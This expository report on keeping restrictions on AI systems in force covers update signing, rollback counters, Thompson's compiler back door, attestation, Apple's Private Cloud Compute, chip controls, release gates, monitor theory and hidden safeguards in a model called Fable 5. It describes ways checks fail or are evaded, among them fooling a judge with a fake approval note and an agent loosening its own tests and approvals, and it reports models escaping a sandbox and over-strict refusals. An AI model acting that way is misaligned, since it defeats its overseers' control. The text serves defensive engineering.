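Requiring all three signatures would cut the risk to about 1 in 8,000, but losing any one key would then block every update, including urgent repairs. If each key has a 5% chance of being lost each year, the firm would lose at least one in 14% of years. If only two of the three signatures are required, the firm can lose one key and still approve updates.

These figures depend on the keys being independent. If all three keys are on laptops that the same IT department manages, one break-in may expose them all. If the three key holders report to the same manager, that manager may be able to get two signatures with one instruction, unless the firm gives a key to someone outside it.

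Developers can sign models as well as programs. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that records the hash of every file in a model and signs the list. A company that downloads an open-weight model can use this to check that nobody has changed the weights since they were signed. But the signature doesn't prevent the company from fine-tuning away the model's refusals. The altered model no longer matches its signature but runs just as well, so signing makes a model tamper-evident at best when the computer's owner wants to remove the restriction.

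### Checking at startup

A signature has no effect unless a program checks it, and an intruder could replace that program too. Secure boot therefore starts from code that nobody can rewrite. The chip's maker puts a small program and a public key in permanent memory. When the computer starts, this program checks the signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the operating system, which checks the payment program.

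Someone who has stolen an administrator's password can no longer remove the cap just by replacing the payment program on the disk, because the computer won't run the replacement. But secure boot doesn't protect a program from changes while it is running. The security company Trail of Bits has demonstrated attacks of this kind on machine-learning software. Its *PCC* (2024) describes one that swaps a model's weights when the model is loaded.

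Secure boot also covers only signed files. If the payment program reads its limit from an unsigned settings file, someone can raise the limit there while every signature remains valid. The firm has to put the limit in the signed program or sign the settings file as well.

### Refusing old versions

Old releases keep their valid signatures, so an attacker can remove a restriction by reinstalling a version that predates it. A counter that only goes up prevents this. The computer records the number of the newest version it has accepted and refuses anything lower. The record has to be stored where software can't reset it. Some chips store it in tiny fuses, which a program can burn but not restore.

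Suppose the firm added the $100 cap in version 7 of the purchasing agent and has now installed version 8. The counter is at 8, and every release needs signatures from two of the three key holders.

| Release offered | Valid signatures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Version 6, from before the cap | 2 | Refused, because 6 is lower than 8 |
| Version 8, after an intruder deleted the cap | 0 | Refused, because the file no longer matches its signatures |
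| Version 9, without the cap | 1 | Refused, because it needs two signatures |
| Version 9, without the cap | 2 | Accepted, and the counter rises to 9 |

In the last row, everything worked as designed. The signatures prove that two authorized people approved version 9, but not that either person noticed the missing cap or had a good reason for removing it. Because of the counter, the computer now rejects version 8, which still had the cap, so the firm needs a version 10 and two more signatures to restore it.

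The counter also blocks a return to the old version when the new one is faulty and the old one was fine. Going back is often the quickest way to make a system safe again, as when OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. If version 8 of the purchasing agent has the cap but places every order twice, the firm will want to go back to version 7 that night, and the counter will prevent it.

The firm could release version 7's code again as version 9. This keeps the protection intact, but two key holders have to sign the release in the middle of the night, under pressure to be quick. Alternatively, the firm could wait a week after each update before raising the counter. During that week, both the firm and an attacker can go back one version.

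A better solution is to separate the version number from the counter and raise the counter only when older versions have become unacceptable. The firm would have set the counter to 7 when it introduced the cap. It could then switch between versions 7 and 8, while version 6 would stay blocked. However, someone has to decide at each release whether to raise the counter. If they forget after adding a restriction, the version without the restriction can still be installed.

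The firm could also create an emergency override that ignores the counter. This is convenient, but anyone who gets hold of the override can install version 6.

### Separate keys for separate jobs

The Update Framework, an open-source design for secure software updates, divides the work of signing among several roles, so that a thief with one key can do only limited damage. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* describes four required roles:

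- Root signs the list of keys that belong to each role, with the number of signatures each role needs.
- Targets signs the hashes and sizes of the files that users should install.
- Snapshot signs a list of which versions of the Targets lists belong together.
- Timestamp signs a short file that identifies the latest snapshot. This file expires quickly, so the role has to keep signing new ones.

The snapshot prevents an attacker from combining genuine files from different versions. Without it, an attacker could install the payment program from version 8 with a settings file from version 6, and the cap might disappear even though both files have valid signatures.

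The timestamp protects against a freeze, in which an attacker keeps sending a computer the files it already has. Suppose version 9 accidentally removed the cap and version 10 restores it. An attacker who hides version 10 keeps the cap off, and the counter doesn't help because it only blocks versions older than the one installed. With the timestamp, the computer can detect that its information has expired, although it still can't get the update.

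The Timestamp role signs so often that its key usually has to be on an internet-connected server, where thieves are most likely to reach it. Someone who steals only this key may be able to hide updates, but can't get a new program accepted. The more powerful keys can stay offline, and the holders of the root keys can replace a stolen key. The Update Framework's *Security* explains that a good system plans for stolen keys.

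Targets can also delegate, letting another group sign certain files. An AI developer could use this to allow its product team to sign changes to the chat window but not to the output filter. The product team then couldn't drop the filter in an ordinary update, though the people with authority over the filter still could.

These measures add work. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a post by the software-signing project Sigstore, calls the regular re-signing "by far the most controversial part" of the design, because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. An attacker can also raise version numbers so high that every genuine update looks old. The program that does the checking can have faults too. The AI vulnerability database AVID (2026) records that one implementation of the framework, go-tuf, failed to prevent some rollbacks before version 0.3.0.

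### A compiler that leaves out the cap

Key holders who read every line of a program's source code before signing can still approve a program that has no cap. The computer runs machine code, which a program called a compiler produces from the source code. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how a compiler can add instructions that aren't in the source.

Ken Thompson, who co-created the operating system Unix, began with a harmless example. The compiler for the language C is written in C. To add a new symbol for a vertical tab, a programmer writes the tab's code number, 11, into the compiler's source, then compiles and installs it. The programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with the new symbol, because the installed compiler already translates that symbol as 11. The number remains in the compiler's machine code even though it no longer appears in the source.

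Thompson used the same trick to hide a back door:

1. He changed the compiler so that, when it compiled the Unix login program, it made the program accept an extra password that he knew.
2. He made a second change, so that when the compiler compiled its own source, it inserted both changes into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this version, installed it, and deleted both changes from the source.

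From then on, anyone who compiled the clean source with the installed compiler got another compiler with the back door. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) reports that Thompson successfully used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. A compiler could also tamper with the payment program by recognizing it and leaving out the comparison with 100. All three key holders could then read the source, see the cap, and still sign a compiled program that lacks it.

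Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and added that the problem affects other tools and even the instructions inside a processor. Nobody can write all of that alone, so later engineers looked for ways to check other people's work.

With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. The three key holders could each compile version 9 on their own computer and sign only if their results matched. An intruder who had altered the program on the firm's build server would then have to alter it on the key holders' computers too.

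Reproducing a build exactly is hard because compilers often include the date or a folder name in their output, or put items in random order. Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2025), in *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*, report that 95.2% of the packages in one release of the operating system Debian were reproducible in November 2023, and 75.8% of those in Arch Linux. Neither system required packages to be reproducible. Few independent groups were repeating the builds, though doing so needn't cost much. Drexel and colleagues ran much of their checking on a refurbished PC.

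A matching build shows that the program came from the published source, but not that the source is sound. If all the builders use the same corrupted compiler, they also get the same corrupted result. The computer scientist David Wheeler developed a test for corrupted compilers, called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, and then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler hasn't been corrupted, the final file should be identical to it. If the suspect compiler contains a hidden change that the second compiler doesn't share, the files will differ. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), Wheeler's dissertation, proves that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrates it on four compilers, one of them deliberately corrupted.

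If builders vary only their compilers, an attacker can corrupt another tool they all share. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) demonstrates this with a utility that runs after the compiler. The builders therefore have to vary all their tools.

None of this works well for a model's weights. The closest equivalent of the source would be the training data and training program, so repeating the build would mean repeating the training, at enormous cost. Even then, small differences in the order of calculations can produce different weights. This is another reason to keep an important restriction in a short program if its rule is simple enough, as the $100 cap is.

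### Public logs and attestation

A developer with valid keys could also secretly give one customer a version without the restriction. A public log makes this harder to hide. The developer adds the hash of every release to a list that anyone can read, and each entry is mathematically linked to the earlier ones, so nobody can remove or change an entry without leaving evidence. If customers' computers accept only releases whose hashes are in the log, the developer has to log that version too.

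The log doesn't block a bad release, so version 9 would get an entry even without the cap. Somebody has to examine the release and notice that the cap is gone, and by then customers may have been using version 9 for weeks.

The log also doesn't show which release a remote server is running, so engineers use attestation to check. A security chip in the server records the hash of each program as it starts and signs the record with a key that never leaves the chip. Another computer can request the signed record and compare it with the log.

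In the purchasing example, the bank could demand an attestation before every payment and refuse to pay unless the firm's server was running version 8. A system administrator might still find a way to start a version without the cap, but that version couldn't spend any money. But attestation only identifies the software, so if the bank's list of acceptable versions included version 9, payments without a cap would go through.

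### Apple's servers for AI requests

Apple combines most of these methods in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The restriction these methods protect is that the servers may use a person's data only to answer the request, and must not keep it or show it to anyone, including Apple's staff.

In the system described in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a server can run only code on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that machine. A security chip loads the list, and nobody can add to it while the server is running. The model's files have the same protection against alteration as the code. Apple also left out the remote-control tools that administrators normally use, so its staff can't get around the privacy rules even to fix an outage. This presumably makes repairs slower.

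Apple records every release in a public log and promises to publish the software within 90 days. Before sending a request, the user's device checks that each server attests to running a release in the log, then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it. Researchers can download the releases and run them on a Mac with the tools described in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. These tools use demonstration models, so they are more useful for examining the code than for testing the answers of the models customers use.

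Apple also guards against physical attacks. It photographs the components of each server in high resolution before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the server reaches the data center. The system hides who sent each request, so an attacker who breaks into one server can't direct a particular person's data to it.

These measures protect well against thieves and individual employees, but much less against Apple itself. Apple signs the server software and writes the iPhone software that checks the servers, so it could release a version with weaker privacy rules, though it would have to do so in public. Outsiders might take some time to find the change, because Apple promised to publish only part of the source code, and machine code is harder to read. When Apple announced the system, the cryptographer Matthew Green noted that it was unclear how much of the machine-learning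 software outsiders would be able to audit, according to Trail of Bits.

In June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending the system to Google's data centers, where it doesn't own the hardware. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that Apple still decides which software may run there and planned to add the full set of protections gradually during a summer preview.

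The expansion relies on confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a program's data in memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine, so that even the machine's owner can't easily read or change it. Google Cloud uses Intel's version for the main processors and Nvidia's for the AI chips, which Nvidia says belong to its Blackwell generation. Both companies sell the products they describe, so their security claims need outside testing.

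In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the secret keys that Intel's processors use for attestation, and showed that an attacker could use them to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing as well. With stolen keys, an attacker can make a server appear to be running approved software when it isn't. The attack requires physical access to a server, which most criminals lack but the company that runs the data center has.

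Apple's design partly accounts for this risk by requiring attestation based on hardware from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Stealing one vendor's keys should therefore not be enough. Apple also keeps its own permanent record of every piece of Google hardware in the system instead of relying on Google's attestation, according to InfoQ (2026).

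An AI company could use the same methods for an output filter. Its customers could then confirm that the running software includes the filter. They would still have to find out separately whether the filter works.

### Restrictions in the chips themselves

Attestation leaves a chip's owner free to run other software unless the owner needs someone else to accept it. Some researchers want AI chips to block certain uses, mainly so that governments can enforce export rules or limit who trains the most powerful models. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposed a security module on each chip that would limit the chip's operation unless the chip had up-to-date software and, where required, a valid license. A chip smuggled to another country could stop working properly once its license ran out. *Hardware-Enabled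 Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a report for RAND, also considered chips that would exchange data at high speed only within a fixed group, which would prevent an owner from combining many small groups into one large system.

Political debate has centered on a more modest idea, verifying where chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to support this. It would help officials find smuggled chips but wouldn't restrict what people run on them. Attestation and encrypted memory, which Apple's system used in 2026, don't restrict what runs on a chip either.

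Nvidia opposes remote shutdown controls, arguing in August 2025 that a built-in "kill switch" would create a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. It has a commercial interest in this argument, since foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington can turn off, but the technical point is sound. Whoever held the licensing keys could shut down chips used by hospitals and banks as well as those used by smugglers, and someone who stole the keys could do the same or issue licenses to anyone. Requiring several keys would reduce this risk but not remove it.

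Chips are also a poor place for detailed rules. A chip can't directly detect whether the numbers it multiplies belong to a vaccine project or a weapons project. It could limit the amount of computation or the number of connected chips, but these are crude measures of danger, and they would become less useful if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power. Chips already sold may lack the necessary hardware, so a new rule could take years to reach most of the world's supply. The owner of a chip also has physical access to it for as long as an attack takes, and TEE.fail succeeded under those conditions.

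## How can each new version be checked for the restrictions of the last?

If two key holders sign a release without the $100 cap, signatures, counters and public logs will not block it. The key holders therefore need a test that fails when the cap is missing, and a rule for when to run it.

### What counts as a version

Software firms usually create a new version when they change the code, but an AI agent can start behaving differently without the firm changing its code. For example, a supplier may retire a model or a data source may change its format (Song, 2026, *Agentic Behavior Engineering*). Song's method for maintaining business agents treats a forced change of model as a new release that has to pass all the checks again. No controlled experiment has tested this method.

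The parts of a language-model service that matter include the weights, the system prompt, the text-generation settings, the documents the model can look up, the filters, and the rules that route requests, according to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026). In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) cite an OpenAI test of how readily its models attack systems they have no permission to touch. OpenAI reported that this tendency could be more than 100 times lower with the harness and system prompt of its products than with those it used for research. The result is preliminary and comes from the developer, but it suggests that a safety test of one configuration may not apply to another with the same weights.

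A developer can track all these parts with a manifest, which lists everything in a release and a fingerprint for each item. The table shows an invented manifest for the purchasing agent, with the fingerprints shortened to four characters.

| Part | Contents | Current release | Proposed release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights file from the supplier | 4c1e | 4c1e |
| System prompt | Standing instructions | 90ab | 90ab |
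| Tool permissions | Search the catalog, submit an order | 7d32 | 7d32 |
| Payment program | Compares each order with the limit | e815 | e815 |
| Payment settings | Limit per order | 2f6b | c09d |
| Order filter | Classifier that blocks personal purchases, with its threshold | 58e4 | 58e4 |
| Tests | Sample orders and the correct response to each | a377 | a377 |

Only the payment settings differ, perhaps because someone has raised the limit to $1,000. Any difference, even a corrected spelling mistake, triggers the full set of checks. The tests have a fingerprint too, so nobody can secretly weaken them along with the limit.

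A fingerprint of a model's weights identifies a version more reliably than a name or version number. *Mingbird* (2026), which presents a harness for small open models, reports that downloading a model twice under the same name produced different weights. The main file was 7.16 GB the first time and 3.50 GB the second. A firm that rents a model from a supplier over the internet can't fingerprint the weights, so it has to trust the supplier's announcements or repeat its tests regularly.

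*Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends comparing the running system prompt's fingerprint with the approved one every time the agent starts a job, and suspending the agent if they differ. Such a check might have stopped the unauthorized edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025, if the person who made the edit couldn't also change the approved fingerprint. Another program has to do the comparing, because an agent that had loosened its own settings could report the old fingerprint.

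### A fixed standard for every version

Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a gradual loss of restrictions. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then lets a new tool write files, and then turns off human approval for that tool. Each change may look minor. If a firm accepts any release that breaks the cap at most one percentage point more often than the last, the rate of violations can rise ten points over ten releases.

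An invariant avoids this because it is a property that every version must have, whatever the last one was like. For the purchasing agent, it could be "no order above $100 reaches a shop". A release that breaks the invariant fails, even if it does everything else better. Song warns about averages, giving the example of an update that raises an agent's accuracy from 86% to 91% but makes it break a rule, such as one on personal data, in 4% of cases. *AgentDevel* (2026) therefore compares versions case by case to find cases that used to pass and now fail.

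Language models can respond differently to the same request, so one success is weak evidence that a restriction works. Song requires safety cases to pass in every repeated trial. Suppose the firm has put the cap only in the system prompt, and the agent ignores it 1% of the time. The agent would still have about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of passing ten trials in a row. The firm would need 299 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the cap is in the payment program, a few orders above and below $100, including one priced in yen, test it much more thoroughly.

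### Writing the test first

Suppose the firm wants the agent to take out subscriptions. A programmer who builds this feature and then tests it may check that a $20 monthly payment goes through, since $20 is below the cap. A programmer who writes the test first has to decide how the cap applies to subscriptions, and may well conclude that a year's subscription costs $240 and needs a manager's approval.

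*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) requires a new feature to pass tests that existed before the feature did, without causing any earlier test to fail, before it can ship. This matters more when an agent is improving itself, because the agent then has to meet a standard it didn't choose. Song likewise forbids a program that improves an agent from changing the criteria for accepting its improvements.

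Song also turns every failure in use into a permanent test. People can retire an outdated test after a review, but they can't drop one to get a release through. The collection therefore keeps growing, and tests that call a language model are slow and expensive. As a compromise, Song runs 5 to 15% of the tests after each edit, always including all the safety tests, and the full collection before a release.

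### Checking that the test can fail

If every version passes a test, the versions may all be good, or the test may be broken. To find out, the firm can delete the cap from a copy of the payment program and run the tests on the copy. If the copy passes, the tests can't detect the loss of the cap. The purpose here is to check the tests, whereas So and colleagues removed safeguards to see whether the remaining ones were enough.

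This would expose tests that pass even when the restriction is missing, a fairly easy mistake to make. Suppose the test asks the agent to buy a $150 chair and passes if no order goes out. The agent may decline because of a sentence in its system prompt, so the test would pass even if the payment program had lost its cap. Hossain and Mahmud found a similar flaw in a test where no model ever attempted the harmful change. The firm needs a second test that sends a $150 order straight to the payment program.

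### Tightening alone, loosening with a person

Under another of Soni's rules, a system may tighten its own policy, but only a person may loosen it. In one demonstration, after some near misses, the system lowered its threshold for notifying a person from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59. The change passed the tests and took effect automatically. Raising the threshold again would have required a person's approval.

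The system can propose changes only to its policy rules, such as a different threshold or a new blocked category. It cannot propose changes to the program that checks its proposals. That program determines whether a change is stricter, regardless of how the system describes it. The program also rejects any proposal whose effects the system predicted wrongly.

It is easy to tell whether changing a number makes a restriction stricter, but it can be hard to tell with a list, as with some of the settings in Hossain and Mahmud's check. For example, replacing one approved shop with another makes the list neither stricter nor looser, so a firm should leave that decision to a person.

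A policy that can tighten by itself may also become too strict. If the purchasing agent had one false alarm a month and lowered its cap by 5% each time, the cap would be about $54 after a year. Anyone able to fake near misses could lower it much faster. The lower threshold in Soni's demonstration also means more notifications for people. Staff who get too many may ignore them, as Knight Capital's staff did with the e-mails about Power Peg.

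### Soni's 291 states

Soni applied these rules to Antahkarana, a program he wrote for running AI agents. Before an agent can act, a control program has to approve the action and issue a token, a signed permit for that one action. The part that carries out actions won't run an action without a valid token. The purchasing agent couldn't use a token for a $40 order of paper to buy a $90 lamp or a second order of paper.

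To check this design, Soni wrote a small model of it that describes only how approvals, tokens and commands from a supervisor interact. A checking program started from the model's initial state, followed every possible next step, and continued until it found no new states. There were 291. In all of them, three invariants held:

- No action happens without a valid token for it.
- No token works twice.
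- An agent does nothing more after a supervisor pauses or stops it.

Soni then deliberately broke the model in three ways. The checker caught each one, finding a 4-step sequence that got round the token, a 5-step sequence that reused a token, and an 8-step sequence in which an agent escaped a supervisor's command. The checker searches shorter sequences first, so these are the shortest possible failures, which makes them easier to understand.

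He then added features in six more releases, including memory, tool use and teams of agents. The number of tests grew from 122 to 563, and he reports that the six core invariants held throughout, unchanged. One release added three features and needed no new invariant.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Soni describes the exhaustive check for only three of the six core invariants. And if a release doesn't change the small model, rerunning the check must give the same result, even if the actual program has changed. A release also needs a test of whether the program still behaves like the model. Soni does this by replaying records of the program's actions and checking that the model allows them. A million such records passed and one with a deliberate bypass failed, but the million were artificial records of legal behavior, so they couldn't reveal illegal behavior by the real program.

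Soni, the only author, designed the system, wrote the tests and graded the results. He acknowledges this, and says that outside attackers had not yet tested the system when he wrote the paper. He also notes that the proof leaves out the learned part that gives each action its risk score. If that part rates a dangerous order as safe, the control program will issue a valid token for it.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

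Even a perfect control program can't enforce every kind of rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a particular bad thing never happens. A violation of such a rule must be recognizable from what the program has done so far, and nothing the program does later can correct it.

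| Rule for the purchasing agent | Can a monitor enforce it by blocking orders? |
|---|---|
| No order above $100 | Yes |
| No more than $100 in total per day | Yes, with a running total and a reliable clock |
| Every payment is eventually followed by a delivery | No, because a late delivery could always still arrive |
| The office never runs out of paper | No, because blocking orders doesn't put paper on the shelf |
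| The choice of shop reveals nothing about the firm's secret projects | No, because this depends on what the agent would have bought if the projects were different |

With the daily total, the agent can no longer buy $120 worth of paper in two orders of $60. After the first order the total is $60, so the monitor blocks the second, which would bring it to $120. It would still allow a $30 order after that.

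Running out of paper is a definite bad event, so the rule against it is a safety property, but the monitor can't prevent it. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds, which a monitor can't enforce because stopping a program doesn't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, later refined the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

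A firm can sometimes replace an unenforceable rule with a stricter one that a monitor can enforce. If the agent always had to use the same shop, its choice of shop would reveal nothing, but the firm could no longer compare prices. Schneider's theory also partly justifies letting a system tighten its own policy, since a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original. He adds that the stricter rule may block some harmless actions, or in the extreme case all of them.

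### Soundness and transparency

A useful monitor must stop bad actions and leave good ones alone. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) calls these requirements soundness and transparency. A monitor is sound if everything it lets through obeys the rule. It is transparent if it doesn't change the meaning of behavior that already obeys the rule. A payment program that rejects every order is sound, but it isn't transparent because it also rejects valid orders.

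*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies these ideas to AI agents that take irreversible actions, such as sending money. Its main theorem concerns a gate that decides on each action before it happens. The gate can enforce a rule both soundly and transparently if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory and information to recognize exactly when the next action would break the rule. The theorem assumes that this information is always correct.

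One direction of the proof is simple, because a gate that recognizes the first bad step can block only that step. The rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment illustrates the other direction. When the agent proposes a payment, a confirmation may still come, so a transparent gate has to allow the payment. If no confirmation ever comes, the rule is broken and the gate can't reverse the payment. Ligatti and colleagues' more powerful monitors can delay an action, so they could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives. This works only if the shop will confirm before it has the money.

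A firm might want to check whether a set of rules could ever block anything, since a rule that can never apply is as useless as a deleted one. Ray also proves that no program can do this for every set of rules if the rules can use two counters that go down as well as up. A program can do it for all rules written in a more limited language, which still covers spending caps and withdrawn permissions. This is a good reason to write restrictions in a simple language even when a more flexible one is available.

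### When a classifier has to recognize the violation

Checking an order's price only requires comparing numbers, but enforcing a rule against personal purchases requires judging whether an item, such as a lamp, is for the office. A classifier that makes this judgment will sometimes miss a forbidden order and sometimes block a permitted one. Lowering its threshold for blocking makes it miss fewer forbidden orders but block more permitted ones.

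Even a classifier that rarely misses a forbidden order can easily let one through if the agent proposes enough of them. Suppose it misses 5% of forbidden orders, independently each time. If the agent proposes 20, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a miss rate of at most about 0.26%, and the classifier would probably have to block many more permitted orders to achieve it.

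Ray tested 23 language models as judges on 97 ordinary tasks and 35 hostile goals. With a threshold chosen to keep misses below 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the hostile goals but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. With a target of 5%, the method blocked everything for all 23 judges. This is probably due more to the small sample than to the judges. By the usual formula, *n* hostile examples can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/(*n* + 1). Only half of the 35 examples were available for choosing each threshold, so the lowest rate the method could guarantee was just over 5%.

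He also put two judges in front of a working agent and ran it 949 times in each set-up.

| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. The larger one blocked far fewer, but its effect on attacks was small enough to be due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, the smaller judge prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present. Ray attributes those 5 successes to the agent trying something else after a block. If he is right, a firm can't predict how a stricter filter will perform from records of an agent that ran without it, and has to test the agent and filter together.

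An attacker can also mislead the judge. Ray added a short note to the text the judges read, claiming that an administrator had given approval. With the note, 8 of 11 judges missed hostile goals clearly more often, by 20 to 60 percentage points, even though the actions were the same. A payment program that compares two numbers is not affected by such a note.

A firm that relies on a classifier therefore can't use "no personal purchases" as an invariant in the same way as the $100 cap. It can set maximum rates for misses and wrongly blocked orders, and test every version against both. It could also replace the rule with a list of approved products, which ordinary code can check. The agent then couldn't buy a new kind of printer ink until someone added it to the list, which only a person could do under the tighten-only rule.

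## How can outsiders tell whether a stated restriction is in force?

A firm can check its own tests by deleting the $100 cap from a copy of its purchasing agent. An AI company's customers, and most researchers and journalists, have no such copy. They have to work out whether a stated restriction is enforced by reading what the company publishes and studying its models' answers.

### Four kinds of mismatch

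Sometimes a developer states a restriction that nothing enforces. Anthropic tested its Claude models' hacking skills in environments that *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) describes as "supposed to be sealed off". The models reached the open internet and got into the real systems of outside organizations.

Developers sometimes also enforce a restriction but hide it from the people it affects. Fable 5 had such a restriction when Anthropic released it.

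A restriction may also work through one route to a model but not another. Anthropic's fix for its models' answers about suicide and self-harm, for example, covered only claude.ai, so someone who tested only that service would have judged the models too favorably.

Finally, a restriction can lapse, as Grok's did for 16 hours in July 2025. Some lapses are deliberate. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 blocks the same risky cybersecurity exchanges as Fable 5, except that it lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic disclosed the change, but a customer who still relies on the June documents will be wrong about what the September model blocks.

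### Fable 5's invisible safeguards

When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its apps notified users whenever the cybersecurity or biology classifiers triggered. Anthropic planned not to notify users when other safeguards limited help with building frontier models, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. The original system card, quoted by Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, said these safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would keep answering, but less well. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. It has since replaced the passage describing how the safeguards would work.

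Anthropic listed three methods for weakening the answers. It could change the user's prompt before the model read it. It could add a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal signals in a chosen direction while it writes. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small number of weights, often extra ones that a host can switch on when needed. A user would see an ordinary answer from Fable 5 and couldn't tell that the model was capable of a better one.

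Anthropic said the purpose was to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. It said it was uncertain how severe this risk was.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports several of the protests that began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, was appalled at losing access to a research tool "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would increase its lead by continuing to use its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere. His objection would still apply if the safeguards were visible.

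Anthropic backed down the day after the launch. It explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Invisible safeguards "can be targeted more narrowly", which Anthropic said had allowed it to launch quickly with very few false positives, meaning harmless requests that a safeguard treats as forbidden. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely.

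A reasonable argument for keeping notices narrow is that someone who gets one with every refusal can reword the request until the notice stops appearing. The developer then has to block the rewordings too, along with more harmless requests that resemble them. Without a notice, someone trying to evade the restriction can't easily tell which wording worked.

Secrecy makes each false positive more harmful. A researcher who unknowingly gets a deliberately weakened answer may abandon a good idea because of it, when a notice would have let them switch to another model or complain. Everyone else has to wonder whether a poor answer is the model's best. It was also hard for outsiders to check Anthropic's claim of very few false positives, since the people wrongly affected wouldn't have known to report it.

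Under the new arrangement, requests about building frontier models got the same visible fallback as those about cybersecurity and biology. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers, but gave no figure. Fable 5's other safeguards were already blocking harmless requests. Anthropic admitted in its launch post that it had made them stricter than ideal, and Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined the company, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

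Anthropic later eased some of these restrictions. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the newer model Claude Opus 5 addressed complaints about Fable 5's frequent fallbacks and its refusals of harmless science questions.

### Three requests in ten thousand

Outsiders learned of the invisible safeguards because Anthropic disclosed them. Finding them without that help would have been very difficult. Suppose testers send Fable 5 requests drawn at random from ordinary traffic, and the safeguards affect a share *p* = 0.0003 of them. The chance that *n* requests include at least one affected request is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For this to reach 95%, the testers need

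*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9997) ≈ 9,985.

About 10,000 requests would therefore be enough; on average, three would be affected. An AI company's larger customers send far more than that. But the testers have to notice that an answer is worse than it should be. If they recognize only one weakened answer in five, they need about 50,000 requests for a 95% chance of spotting one. If they also mistake 1% of ordinary answers for weakened ones, every 10,000 requests will produce about 100 false alarms and at most a few correct detections.

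Outsiders would find it hard to get a random sample of real requests, because they don't see other people's traffic. A tester who asks only about recipes and holidays could send a million requests without triggering a safeguard on chip design. Testers could instead recruit organizations at random and examine their requests. If fewer than 0.1% of organizations are affected, testers would need to recruit at least about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including an affected one.

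Anthropic's disclosure made the search far easier, because testers could now ask about pretraining pipelines. If half of such requests trigger the safeguards, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five will. Testers would still need to know how well Fable 5 answers the same questions without the safeguards, and Anthropic didn't offer the public a version without them.

### Repeating a test on each version

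Outsiders can send the same forbidden requests to every new version of a model and count the refusals. Small changes take many requests to detect. Suppose a model used to refuse 99% of such requests and now refuses 95%. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, a tester needs about 280 requests per version for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. If the refusal rate falls only to 98%, the tester needs about 2,300 per version.

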